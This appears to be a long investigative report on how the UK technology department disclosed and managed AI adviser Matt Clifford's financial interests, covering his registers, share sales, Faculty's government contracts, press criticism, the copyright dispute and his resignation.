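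Those mitigations were in section 11 of Clifford's terms as reviewer, which DSIT annexed to its reply. The register, as updated in February 2025, does not include them. It sets out conditions only for his later post as adviser, not for his seat on the institute's advisory board.

This matters most for the four months between the end of Clifford's review post and the publication of the plan. He knew what he had recommended and ministers were deciding what to accept, but investors did not yet know the recommendations or the decisions. The register lists no condition on his investments in that period. His terms as reviewer may well have included restrictions that continued after the job ended. If they resembled the ten-week limit he later accepted as adviser, they would have expired on 12 November 2024, two months before the government published the plan.

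### Saul Klein's declaration

For Klein, the department referred the requester to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024). It lists ten directorships for him, including one at Faculty Science Limited, Faculty's legal name. It lists no shares for him, though the same pages describe some of his colleagues as shareholders in particular companies.

Klein is executive chairman of Phoenix Court, the group that includes the venture firm LocalGlobe. LocalGlobe invested in Faculty in January 2016, when the company had about ten staff, according to a statement by Faculty's other main investor, Apax (2026). The annual report therefore shows that Klein helped to govern Faculty, but not that his firm had money in it.

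Klein joined DSIT's board as an interim member in April 2023 and attended all five meetings held that financial year. Members had to declare any relevant interest at the start of a meeting and take no part in the item concerned. DSIT said it held no correspondence between the permanent secretary and Klein about his declaration from March and April 2023, the only months the request covered. He may have completed a form that nobody thought needed discussion. DSIT's *Register of interests for the Departmental Board in 2024/25* (2024) does not list him, so he had probably left by October 2024.

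Recusal works reasonably well for a board like this one, because a director can leave the room when Faculty comes up on the agenda. It is harder for an adviser who talks to ministers and officials about AI all week without a set agenda, and DSIT wrote a much longer set of conditions for Clifford.

### Fifty holdings without values

The February 2025 version of DSIT's register lists 50 investments. Clifford had held 40 of them directly, including Faculty, which he had sold by then. He held four more through a partnership called EF3 Holdings and had money in six private funds. This was far more than the public learned about Hogarth's investments, and more than ARIA published about Clifford. ARIA's members had disclosed personal shareholdings to the agency, but it did not publish them, according to its 2024 register, which was updated the same day DSIT's went online.

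A list of company names is hard to use without the value of each stake, because a £500 stake in a failing company looks the same as a £5 million stake in a successful one. DSIT also doesn't describe what most of the companies do, so a reader has to look up firms such as Anikin or Onin one at a time.

The list shows that Clifford and Hogarth had financial ties to each other. Clifford was an investor in Plural Platform, a fund run by Hogarth's firm, and owned shares in Phasecraft, the quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. He also owned shares in Helsing, a defence AI company that Plural had backed. Hogarth chaired the institute, and Clifford sat on the board that advised it. Technology investors in London's small venture industry commonly own parts of the same companies, and there is nothing improper in that. But an advisory board is supposed to be able to tell a chair that he is wrong,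 and the published conditions do not cover these ties.

The register also lists Clifford's outside jobs. He was still chief executive of Entrepreneur First and sat on the investment advisory committee of another venture firm, Samos. He was an unpaid director of several organisations, including Accurx, which sells software to the NHS, and Code First Girls, a technical education provider he had co-founded. DSIT recorded that a member of his family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had recently finished a secondment to the department.

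### What he could do with his investments

DSIT's register reproduces fifteen conditions from the terms of Clifford's appointment as adviser. The opening conditions are fairly standard and required him to declare his own interests and those of close relatives, review the declaration every year, and get the permanent secretary's agreement before taking any new job. He also agreed in advance that information about his conflicts could be released under the Freedom of Information Act.

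Under the terms, a company fell within "the Scope" if AI applications, AI models, AI safety tools, digital skills in the UK, or computing and digital infrastructure made up the main or a significant part of its business. This definition was much wider than the test for Hogarth, and would presumably cover Helsing, Code First Girls and the San Francisco Compute Company, which were all on Clifford's list. The register does not show which of his companies DSIT placed inside the Scope.

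The terms mostly froze his position in companies within the Scope. He could not make new investments, take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes, or change the size of a holding without the permanent secretary's written agreement. He also could not alter his stake in a fund where he was a passive minority investor if his share of any single company in it was worth more than an estimated £2,500. For example, someone who owns 0.2% of a fund that has put £2 million into one company has an indirect interest of £4,000 in that company, so the freeze would apply. If the fund had put in £1 million, the interest would be £2,000 and the fund would be exempt.

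A freeze works well against trading on confidential information. An adviser who hears that the government is about to fund new data centres cannot buy shares in a company that will supply them. But he can still profit from shares he already owns. Suppose he has £50,000 of shares in a business that rents out computing power. He advises ministers to expand computing power, they agree, and the shares double in value. He can't sell them while he is in office, but he can sell them for £100,000 when he leaves.

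The rule on early sales could encourage an adviser whose shares had risen to wait until his term ended before selling. If Clifford asked to sell a holding during his term, the permanent secretary could decide whether he kept any gain above its value on the day before he started. The condition applied only "for the period of your appointment", so afterwards he could sell without permission and keep the whole gain.

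### The sale of his Faculty shares

The terms required Clifford to sell his shares in only one company, Faculty. He had to use "reasonable endeavours" to do so as soon as he reasonably could. If he could not sell within six months, he and the department would decide together what to do.

The sale price could not be higher than the shares' price when Clifford signed the agreement. Unlike Hogarth, whose price was fixed, he could sell for less if the shares fell. The maximum could be the company's most recent valuation or, if there had been none in the past twelve months, a price determined by Clifford and the company. In that case he had to discuss the price with DSIT, though the terms do not say that officials could reject it.

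The date was less strict than it looks because Clifford had been working on the government's AI plans since July 2024. A price fixed when he signed his terms as adviser, presumably in January 2025, would include any rise during the six months in which he wrote the plan and ministers considered it. The start of the review would have been a better date, though his unpublished terms as reviewer may have dealt with this by requiring an earlier sale or fixing an earlier price.

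In January 2025 the department described the sale of his relevant interests as "ongoing", according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund*. On 24 February, six weeks into the six months he was allowed for the sale, DSIT updated the register to say he had sold all his Faculty shares. The department did not publish the price, the size of the stake or the buyer's name.

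### Entrepreneur First and the period after he left

The terms required Clifford to give up a large part of his job as chief executive of his own investment firm, Entrepreneur First. From the start of his appointment until ten weeks after it ended, he could not take part in any of the firm's investment decisions or give it investment advice. He also could not advise companies within the Scope that the firm had invested in.

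Entrepreneur First itself could continue to invest in AI. The only limit was a promise that it would not invest in companies within the Scope that Clifford had advised or coached since his appointment. The rule was sensible, because founders can learn a lot from a well-informed coach's questions. But Clifford still owned shares in Entrepreneur First and would benefit if its investments did well, whoever had chosen them.

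Clifford announced that he would leave the post at the end of July 2025, more than five months early (UKTN, *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor*, 2025). The ten weeks, counted from then, would have run out on about 9 October. The Business Appointment Rules applied to senior special advisers for two years. Ten weeks might be long enough for news about one funding decision to become public, but it is short for someone who knows what the government intends to build, buy and regulate over several years.

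The permanent secretary could also release Clifford early, but first had to confirm that he had no commercially valuable confidential information about policy for the "sub-sector" in which he wanted to invest. The extent of this power is unclear, because the condition refers to the obligations in "section 11". Number 11 in the published list is the ten-week limit. But the reference probably follows the numbering of the original letter, because another condition refers to confidentiality clauses in "section 9", and number 9 in the list is about selling Faculty. Section 11 of Clifford's terms as reviewer contained all of his mitigations. If his letter as adviser had the same layout, the permanent secretary could lift much more than the ten-week limit.

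The last condition required Clifford to discuss with the permanent secretary, at the end of his appointment, whether he knew anything important that was not public and how it might affect his "future approach to investments". The terms did not specify what should follow from that discussion. None of the fifteen conditions restricted which company could employ him afterwards, and Clifford went on to lead international affairs at Anthropic.

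| | Hogarth, as chair of the taskforce and institute | Clifford, as AI Opportunities Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those directly within the body's scope | Those with a main or significant business in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure |
| Existing shares | Sell, or give up any personal gain | Keep without trading, except for Faculty, which he had to sell |
| Sale price | As at June 2023, when he became chair | For Faculty, no more than when he signed; for others, the permanent secretary decided whether he could keep a gain |
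| New investments | None directly related to the body's work | None in the companies covered |
| Role in his own firm | Out of decisions on companies directly within scope | Out of all investment decisions |
| Government procurement | Out of decisions involving companies in which he had an interest | Out of any public sector procurement decision |
| After leaving | No limit among the published requirements | Ten weeks away from his firm's investment decisions, and a discussion about inside information |

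Clifford's terms were stricter than Hogarth's on nearly everything he might do, but Hogarth's were stricter on what he could own. Clifford's terms therefore protect better against an adviser trading on confidential information, while Hogarth's protect better against an adviser's own wealth influencing the advice, at least for the companies they covered.

### The duty to withdraw, and advice on a whole sector

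One of the general conditions, which comes from the Code of Conduct, said that Clifford must remove himself from the "discussion or determination" of matters in which he had a financial interest. This duty suits a board member whose company has applied for a grant, but it is much harder to apply to Clifford's job. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* said that he would advise on policies "designed to grow the UK AI sector", and he had a financial interest in many companies in that sector. On a literal reading, he would have had to withdraw from most of the work that the Prime Minister had appointed him to do.

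The department must have read the duty more narrowly, perhaps as covering only decisions about particular companies. American regulations make a similar distinction explicitly. Clifford's terms did not specify which decisions the duty covered, so he and his officials had to decide topic by topic.

The terms, for example, put digital skills within the Scope, and Clifford was a director and shareholder of Code First Girls. He could not invest more in the company or take part in awarding it a contract. But no published condition required him to stay out of discussions about how much the government should spend on training programmers, though that spending could affect the company more than a single contract would.

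The recusal from procurement has the same weakness. It kept him from choosing suppliers, but an adviser can create work for AI suppliers in general by recommending that departments use more AI. *Harnessing the power of AI*, a report by the Kennedy Memorial Trust, the charity of which he was a trustee, adds that he would be an ambassador to leading AI companies and advise on Britain's "sovereign AI capability", roughly its ability to develop AI without depending on other countries. Such work seldom involves choosing between named companies.

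The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Advice about a whole sector affects thousands of companies, and one investor's gain from it is usually small and uncertain. Ministers decided what to accept, and officials worked on the plan alongside Clifford. Selling 50 illiquid holdings for a one-year unpaid job would have been slow and expensive, and few investors would have agreed to it. Clifford told Democracy for Sale that conflicts had to be "carefully managed" and that he believed DSIT's mitigations achieved that.

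This defence would be stronger if the department had published the values of the holdings. Fifty holdings might be spread so evenly that no policy would affect Clifford's wealth much, or two or three of them might make up most of it. DSIT could also have listed a few subjects, such as digital skills and the supply of computing power, on which he would always state his interest before giving advice. That would have been no burden to him, and ministers would have known when to get a second opinion.

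DSIT also said in the terms that it did not expect Clifford's roles at the AI Safety Institute and ARIA to conflict with the adviser's post. This judgement did not involve money, but it is open to question because a bad result in the institute's tests may embarrass a company that the adviser is trying to attract to Britain. The department asked Clifford to report any conflict he noticed between the jobs, which left the matter largely to him.

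### Faculty's government contracts and its sale to Accenture

Faculty had more government business than most start-ups. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* reported that it worked for the Vote Leave campaign in 2016, won 20 public contracts between 2018 and 2021, and had public sector contracts worth about £45 million over three years. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* put the total at £26.6 million or more, based on official disclosures. The two outlets may have counted different periods or contracts.

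Several of the contracts overlapped with Clifford's public roles. On 5 September 2023, while he was preparing the AI Safety Summit, the government awarded Faculty a £487,325 contract for AI safety research linked to the summit. The contract ended on 3 November, the day after the summit, and was a direct award, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2023), an official website for public contracts. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute, which he was by then helping to advise, awarded Faculty £1,054,475 for research that included AI-written scam emails and ways of getting round models' safeguards. There was no competition because "the services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons", according to the notice on Find a Tender (2024). The Find a Tender notice for the summit contract gave the same reason.

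That explanation is plausible, since few British companies had tested advanced models in 2023, but Computing noted that some people questioned it. The explanation also makes DSIT's decision that Faculty was outside the scope of Hogarth's work look rather narrow. The institute he chaired was paying Faculty for safety research within seven months of his appointment.

On 16 October 2024, six days after DSIT published Clifford's register, the institute awarded Faculty another £298,630 to study how people might attack AI systems' safeguards, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Clifford was still on the institute's advisory board and had not finished selling his shares. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), a further order to Faculty, is dated 20 December.

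None of these records shows that Clifford had any part in the awards, and an advisory board does not normally choose suppliers. Faculty had other connections to government. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, had sat on the AI Council, which advised ministers, according to *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026). Computing reported that the company had also lent a member of staff to the office of Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, to give technical advice on AI policy. The awards still explain why Clifford's shares needed special treatment, and why it would have been better to require the sale in 2023.

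After selling his stake in Faculty, Clifford still had a link to the company. He had an interest in Hadean Supercomputing through EF3 Holdings, and Hadean was working with Faculty on AI for military drones, according to the Morning Star.

Clifford could have profited from a later contract linked to his advice if he had kept his shares in Faculty. In September 2025 the Home Office hired the company to help build its central AI infrastructure, awarding £600,000 at first, with a maximum of about £6 million. The Contracts Finder (2025) notice says the department needed the work to meet ambitions in the "Prime Minister's AI Action Plan". By then Clifford had sold his shares and left the adviser's post, so he did not profit from the contract as a shareholder.

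On 6 January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, and Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the purchase. On 7 January Faculty won a £4.5 million contract to support AI pilots at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, according to Contracts Finder (2026). Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms of the takeover. But Apax said Faculty had become a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion, and had quadrupled its revenues in four years.

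At that valuation, every 0.1% of Faculty would be worth about $1 million before tax and any prior claims by other investors. Clifford sold at least ten months before the deal, so he probably gave up a substantial gain, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing his stake and sale price.

The price cap probably accounts for little of that loss. If he signed the terms in January 2025 and sold by 24 February, the cap could have denied him only about six weeks of gains. He would have missed the later gains even if he had sold at the full market price, because he no longer owned the shares. A cap matters more when a sale takes longer, as some of Hogarth's may have done. In Clifford's case, it mainly removed any reason to delay selling.

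Klein was the other shareholder in the 2024 request. DSIT never published any requirement for him or his firm, LocalGlobe, to sell, and LocalGlobe was still an investor when Accenture made its offer. In the statement announcing the deal, Klein said his firm was proud to have backed Faculty since 2016.

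## 2025: What the published register left out, the press reports and Clifford's resignation

In the week after the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that DSIT's register for Matt Clifford did not include several of his interests in AI. In March 2025 the newsletter added that his firm, Entrepreneur First, had stakes in 449 technology companies, which the register covered in a single line. Both reports were mainly about the department's choices. The newsletter understood that Clifford had told DSIT about the missing interests, so the reports are not evidence that he hid them from the government.

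### The advisory seat at Hakluyt Capital

Clifford joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital in June 2024, a month before he started work on the plan. Hakluyt Capital, which grew out of the advisory firm Hakluyt, runs a £40 million fund with stakes in several AI businesses. Former MI6 officers founded Hakluyt, which has close ties to Labour. Democracy for Sale noted that when Clifford joined, Hakluyt Capital was advertising a network that could help companies "navigate tricky regulatory challenges" and reach decision-makers at potential customers.

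The fund's creator, Varun Chandra, became the Prime Minister's business and investment adviser in July 2024. He still had a stake in the fund while he held top-level meetings on AI policy, according to openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI*. openDemocracy also reported that Hakluyt had spent several thousand pounds on transport for Peter Kyle in Silicon Valley while Labour was in opposition, which Kyle declared as a donation in kind. Kyle later chose Clifford to lead the review when he was Technology Secretary. Democracy for Sale did not report that Hakluyt had influenced that choice or anything in the plan.

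When the newsletter asked why the register did not list Hakluyt Capital, DSIT replied that Clifford had left the company, but his name was still on its website. Hakluyt Capital then said that he had stepped down that week, as the newsletter was asking its questions. His departure does not explain the omission, because DSIT first published the register in October 2024, when he had been on the advisory board for about four months.

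Clifford said that the role was unpaid and that he had never attended a board meeting or advised the board on any AI company. If so, he had little to gain from the seat, and the newsletter did not report that he owned any part of the fund. But the Code of Conduct also covers non-financial interests, and by February 2025 DSIT's register listed a similar seat at the venture firm Samos.

ARIA's register of interests, dated 15 January 2025, did list Clifford as a member of Hakluyt Capital's advisory committee. ARIA promised to update the register publicly at the end of each quarter, so this version may not have been online when the newsletter made its enquiries. Still, it is hard to see why DSIT, which sponsored ARIA, left out a post that ARIA was willing to publish.

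### The stake in Accurx

Accurx sells software that GP surgeries and hospitals use to message patients and book appointments. It had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. Democracy for Sale reported that, according to company filings, Entrepreneur First held about 12% of Accurx on behalf of Clifford and other investors.

DSIT's February 2025 register lists Clifford as an unpaid director of Accurx but does not mention the stake. This omission is arguably worse than leaving out the Hakluyt seat, because a reader would assume he gave his time to the company and had no money in it. If Accurx were worth £100 million, for example, the 12% stake would be worth £12 million. Nobody outside the group can tell how much of that would belong to Clifford.

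Clifford stressed that he had never worked on health or NHS policy that touched on Accurx's business. The newsletter did not dispute this.

### The list of 449 companies

In January DSIT refused to publish a full list of Clifford's financial interests. Democracy for Sale understood that the department considered details of Entrepreneur First's investments commercially sensitive. DSIT did not answer when the newsletter asked how it had weighed this against the need for transparency.

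The newsletter then asked for the list under the Freedom of Information Act and received it within about two months. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, published in mid-March, counted 449 companies, many of them in health technology and life sciences. Clifford also had dozens of holdings in his own name, which DSIT had already published.

Start-ups can have good reasons to keep their investors' names private, but the Act lets a department withhold commercially sensitive information only when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. DSIT released the names in March, effectively accepting that it could not justify withholding them. It could have published them in January, when ministers were announcing their response to Clifford's recommendations.

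The number of companies is a poor guide to how much money he had at stake. Suppose an adviser owns a fifth of an investment firm that owns 8% of a start-up worth £5 million. The firm's stake is worth £400,000, and the adviser's share of it is £80,000. If the firm manages the stake for outside investors and keeps only a fifth of any profit, the adviser's share is below £16,000. Most start-ups fail, so many of the 449 stakes were probably worth very little.

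Together, the valuable ones could still be worth a lot. According to Clifford's LinkedIn profile, the companies built at Entrepreneur First were worth over $11 billion combined, and 1% of that is over $110 million. His share of the firm and a list of its ten largest holdings would have been more useful for judging a conflict of interest than all 449 names.

| Interest | Did DSIT know? | In DSIT's register? | Other public source |
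|---|---|---|---|
| Seat at Hakluyt Capital | Yes, as Democracy for Sale understood | No | Hakluyt Capital's website; ARIA's January 2025 register |
| Directorship of Accurx | Yes | Yes, in the February 2025 version | ARIA's January 2025 register |
| Share of the 12% of Accurx | Probably, as part of his interests through Entrepreneur First | No | Company filings, which do not show his own share |
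| Entrepreneur First's 449 companies | Yes | Only the firm's name | Freedom of Information release, March 2025 |
| Value of his shareholdings | Apparently, since it withheld such values in October 2024 | No | None |

### The replies and the criticism

DSIT told Democracy for Sale in January that Clifford had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". The department and Clifford also pointed to the conditions he had accepted. Neither replied to the newsletter's questions about the list before it published its March report.

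These replies addressed whether the department knew about the interests and what it had done about them, but the critics were asking why the public did not know. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life and former Westminster leader of the Scottish National Party, called the decision not to publish everything a "failure of government". Sue Hawley, who runs the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, called the story "deeply worrying" and warned that people might conclude that vested interests were directing AI strategy. After the March release, her colleague George Havenhand said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised serious questions about whether DSIT was managing the conflicts robustly.

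Havenhand's inference goes a little too far, because a department can manage a conflict well in private, and the conditions Clifford had accepted as adviser did cover his firm's investments. But the public could not check them without knowing what the firm owned. In an earlier case, in 2024, the government published a declaration of interests for Simon Blagden, a Conservative donor who headed its broadband agency, only after the same newsletter had written about him.

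It is unclear whether the omissions broke any rules. On a plain reading, the Code's minimum standard for public declarations covers the Hakluyt seat and the Accurx stake, but the Cabinet Office's 2024 instructions made publication optional for direct appointees. Nobody has published a finding that either Clifford or DSIT broke the rules.

DSIT's October 2024 reply to the request about shareholders in Faculty now looks incomplete, because it did not mention leaving out anything for commercial reasons. If Clifford had already declared the Hakluyt seat and his firm's companies, the requester could not have known that the register listed only some of his interests. The department has not said when he declared them.

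### Who gained from the plan's recommendations

The more serious charge was that the plan served Clifford's interests. An overlap between the two does not prove this, because ministers had asked for a plan to make Britain's AI sector globally competitive, and even an author with no shares would have recommended measures that help AI companies. It is more informative to check how closely the companies favoured by particular recommendations match those Clifford held shares in.

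Several recommendations in the UK government's published plan concern computing power. One is to expand the AI Research Resource, a pool of publicly funded computers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. Another is to create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning approval and power faster. Chip makers, data centre developers and energy companies would benefit most, and few of those appear among Clifford's named holdings. The nearest are the San Francisco Compute Company, a marketplace for time on AI chips, and Hadean Supercomputing, whose software spreads large simulations across many computers. Neither depends much on British planning law, and free public computing could take customers away from such businesses. Entrepreneur First's start-ups might gain as users, since computing is often one of an AI company's largest expenses.

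The match is closer for government procurement. Clifford wanted departments to offer small sums quickly for trials of AI products and add more controls only as the spending grew. Start-ups would be paid for each round of a competition they got through, and national tenders would encourage new suppliers. Young companies often can't afford to spend a year bidding for a contract they may not win, so these changes would help the kind of business that Entrepreneur First creates.

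The evidence on Accurx is more mixed. The plan's model for a national tender was an NHS fund that gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, for AI diagnostic tools. Accurx makes messaging software, not diagnostic tools, which supports Clifford's statement that he had kept away from its part of health policy. But the procurement recommendations apply to the whole public sector, including the NHS. Accurx was already an established supplier, so they might bring it more business or new competitors.

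Other procurement proposals could hurt existing suppliers. Clifford recommended that the government sometimes build its own tools, publish code as open source where possible and require contractors to keep adopting newer technology. Faculty, a consultancy with large government contracts, could easily lose work under such rules, and Clifford owned shares in it when the plan appeared.

The overlap is strongest for recommendation 50, the last in the plan, which proposed a new unit called UK Sovereign AI. The unit would invest directly in companies, join funding rounds, promise to buy products that did not exist yet and help to create new businesses. A new investor with public money benefits anyone who already owns shares in young AI companies. For example, an early investor with 8% of a start-up worth £5 million has a stake worth £400,000. If the state later invests £5 million at a price that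 values the existing business at £20 million, the early investor's share falls to 6.4% of a company now worth £25 million, but the stake is worth £1.6 million on paper.

Investors like Entrepreneur First therefore had a lot to gain from the unit, although a state body that founds companies and recruits entrepreneurs could also compete with them. The June 2025 spending review set aside up to £500 million for the unit, according to The Stack's *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down*. A venture investor later chaired the fund that grew out of it.

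Clifford was an adviser to the Prime Minister by the time of that spending review. As with spending on digital skills, no published condition specifically kept him out of discussions about the unit's budget.

Other recommendations, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute, better-funded regulators and a copyright-cleared data set of British media for training AI, offered investors little direct benefit. Many had support from people with no stake in Clifford's companies. Lord Holmes, a peer with technology interests, called the plan "an excellent report" in the Lords and argued that its breadth showed the need for AI regulation across the economy.

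Some of the main recommendations, especially on procurement and the sovereign unit, would help the kind of company Clifford's firm owned. There is no evidence that he wrote any of them for that reason, and several would not have benefited him or would have cost him money. An investor may also sincerely believe that what is good for start-ups is good for Britain. The plan's first principle is "Be on the side of innovators", and Clifford would presumably have believed that even if he had sold all his investments.

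### The copyright dispute

Recommendation 24 caused the most argument. In it, Clifford recommended that Britain make its rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU". Text and data mining means using software to analyse large amounts of material, and it includes copying books, articles and music to train AI models. In Britain, a company generally needs the copyright owner's permission to do this commercially. EU law allows it unless the owner has opted out.

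The government was already consulting on this when the plan came out. Four weeks earlier, on 17 December 2024, it had proposed an exception similar to the EU's, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). The copyright industries objected that the plan had endorsed one option while ministers were supposedly still considering all of them. Their representatives called the plan's position "deeply concerning", according to Complete Music Update's *Copyright group says UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan stance on data mining*.

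It is unclear whether Clifford's review shaped the consultation or whether its recommendation simply followed government policy. His post as reviewer ended on 3 September, so ministers may have known his view well before December. But the plan's footnotes cite web pages accessed on 15 October and 3 December, which suggests that somebody was still editing the text three months after his post ended.

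Developers of large general-purpose models, such as Google and OpenAI, have the most to gain from an exception because they need huge amounts of text. Few of Clifford's named holdings train models of that kind. Echobox and Permutive, both on his list, sell software to news publishers, many of which opposed the change. The clearest potential beneficiary is listed in the register as "Causally, Inc". This appears to be Causaly, which the start-up directory Seedtable describes as a tool for biomedical research. Its software reads scientific papers, so an exception could save it licence fees, though large scientific publishers would probably opt out.

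Democracy for Sale focused on a less direct link, through the Startup Coalition, an industry group that lobbied for the exception. Google helped fund the group. Entrepreneur First also supported it and had stakes in at least eight companies involved in it. Tom Shinner, Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer, sat on the coalition's board. Democracy for Sale reported, citing official records, that ministers had met the group about once a month on average to discuss AI regulation and copyright. The Startup Coalition replied that it represented British start-ups and that nobody should be shocked that it regularly talked to ministers and officials.

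The plan cites the Startup Coalition once, in a footnote about the cost and complexity of visas, which does not show that the group influenced what Clifford wrote about copyright. But a senior employee of Clifford's firm was helping to run the group while it campaigned for one of his recommendations. The group was open about its aims. Its deputy director, Vinous Ali, gave evidence on AI and copyright at a joint session of two Commons committees, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament. Entrepreneur First listed its support for the group on its website. DSIT could have added the connection to Clifford's register without harming anyone's commercial interests.

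Beeban Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, led the opposition in the Lords. In February 2025 she called the consultation "fixed" in favour of AI companies. She had persuaded peers to add clauses to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that kept the duty on AI companies to seek a licence. Kidron's *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* says the clauses would also have made operators of web scrapers and general-purpose models with links to Britain comply with its copyright law. Parliament passed the Bill without the clauses in June 2025.

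Kidron's criticism of the plan itself was about access more than Clifford's shares. She told the Lords on 13 June that the Prime Minister had confirmed the government accepted all 50 recommendations, yet private discussions on copyright, data and sovereign AI "appear to be dominated by overseas interests" (Kidron (2025), in *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). She said British AI companies constantly complained to her that they struggled to be heard. Long before the copyright consultation came out, she had asked to meet the minister responsible for data, and another minister had told her there was nothing to report yet. If she was right, the government's approach mainly benefited large American companies, and a British start-up investor's portfolio does little to explain that approach.

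The government has since acknowledged, in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, that the effect of existing copyright law on the economy is uncertain. In March 2026, a Lords committee was still urging ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). Fourteen months after the plan came out, recommendation 24 had not changed the law, so neither Clifford nor anyone else had yet made money from it.

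### Whether one investor should have written the plan

The case for using an adviser like Clifford is that he knew how people start and fund AI companies and could reach their founders directly. According to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025), the government valued both his expertise and his deep ties to Silicon Valley. He had run an international summit for the previous government and was willing to work unpaid for the new one. A civil servant with no investments might have produced a plan with fewer conflicts of interest, but might also have understood less about why start-ups avoid selling to the state.

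An unnamed industry source told Democracy for Sale that "of course, you want entrepreneurs involved", but objected to the government giving one man the job of writing the policy and then accepting all his recommendations on the day he published them. The source said his firm had made more AI investments than any other in Europe. Leaving that ranking aside, the objection is a good one, because it concerns how much depended on one person.

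Ministers had time to consider Clifford's advice before accepting it on the day it was published, because his review post had ended four months earlier. They agreed to 48 of the recommendations in full and to two only in part, according to Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*. But the public received the advice and the decision together. Publishing the plan in the autumn, with a list of Clifford's interests, would have allowed outsiders to challenge particular points before the government decided.

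Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy at Cambridge, wanted the government to consult more widely. She told Democracy for Sale that many people in civil society were frustrated by their lack of access to ministers. A small panel that included an investor, a public sector buyer and someone from the creative industries would probably have been slower than Clifford was alone. But his investments would have mattered less, because the other members could have disagreed with him before the text reached ministers.

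### The resignation

On 20 June 2025 Clifford announced on LinkedIn that he would leave the adviser's post at the end of July. "I have a sick family member who I need to spend more time with," he wrote, adding that the year had been very intense (Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). He gave the reason to address speculation about why he was leaving, and described his time in government as a "tour of duty" (Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*).

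Downing Street confirmed that Clifford was leaving for family reasons. He was on good terms with Number 10 and might return to help later, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025). No evidence has emerged that the press reports caused him to resign. He stayed for more than three months after the second report and gave five weeks' notice. He also remained chair of ARIA, which would have been surprising if ministers had lost confidence in how he handled his interests.

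Clifford also remained chair of Entrepreneur First. DSIT's February register had listed him as the firm's chief executive, but Nugent described him as its former chief executive. The change probably reduced his role in running the firm, but it did not by itself affect any shares he owned in it.

Clifford announced his departure about a week after the spending review gave AI £2 billion, including the money for the sovereign unit. The government had not named a successor. Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told The Stack that he had been the "public face of UK AI globally" and that his departure exposed how fragile the arrangements for carrying out the plan were. Critics of his conflicts of interest had raised much the same problem, which was the government's reliance on one part-time, unpaid adviser for a large part of its AI policy.

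On 15 August, about two weeks after Clifford's last day, the government announced that Jade Leung would replace him (UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025)). She would divide her time between Number 10 and her existing job at the AI Security Institute. She had previously led governance work at OpenAI (Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025)). Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser" (UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025)).

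Leung came from an AI laboratory and a government institute and did not run an investment firm, so her appointment did not raise the problem of a large portfolio. But people who have worked at AI companies often own shares in them, and the government did not say in its announcement whether she had any financial interest in OpenAI.

### ARIA's registers after he left

By 21 July 2025, ARIA had removed the Hakluyt seat from its register, which then correctly listed Clifford as a director of Accurx and adviser to the Prime Minister. ARIA's register of 9 January 2026 still listed him as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, more than five months after he had left that role, although ARIA stated in the introduction that it did not publish expired interests.

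Probably nobody had revised his entry. It also still used the name AI Safety Institute, which the government had changed eleven months earlier, although ARIA had used the new name in the entry for one of its programme directors. A reader would have thought that the chair of a public research funder was still advising Downing Street, though the mistake did not hide any money.

In January 2025 ARIA published Clifford's Hakluyt seat, which DSIT had left out, but it still did not publish its members' personal shareholdings. DSIT had published Clifford's. Anyone who wanted a reasonably full picture of his interests had to combine the two registers with the company filings and, from March 2025, the list DSIT had released to a newsletter.

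## Late 2024 to mid-2026: How the rules on advisers' interests were rewritten

A month after DSIT published its first registers for Clifford and Hogarth, the public spending watchdog reported on how public bodies handle outside interests. Over the next twenty months, the Cabinet Office published guidance on direct ministerial appointments and revised it twice, ministers closed the committee that advised on jobs taken after leaving government, and a new ethics commission recommended tighter rules. All of this had more to do with concerns about pandemic contracts and an ambassador's appointment than with AI advisers.

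### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) examined six public bodies closely, including the Cabinet Office and NHS England. In August 2024, the auditors also surveyed all 16 ministerial departments, which must have included DSIT, and 19 other large bodies. They did not look for new conflicts or test whether declarations were complete, so their findings concern procedures and are not evidence of how well DSIT dealt with Hogarth or Clifford.

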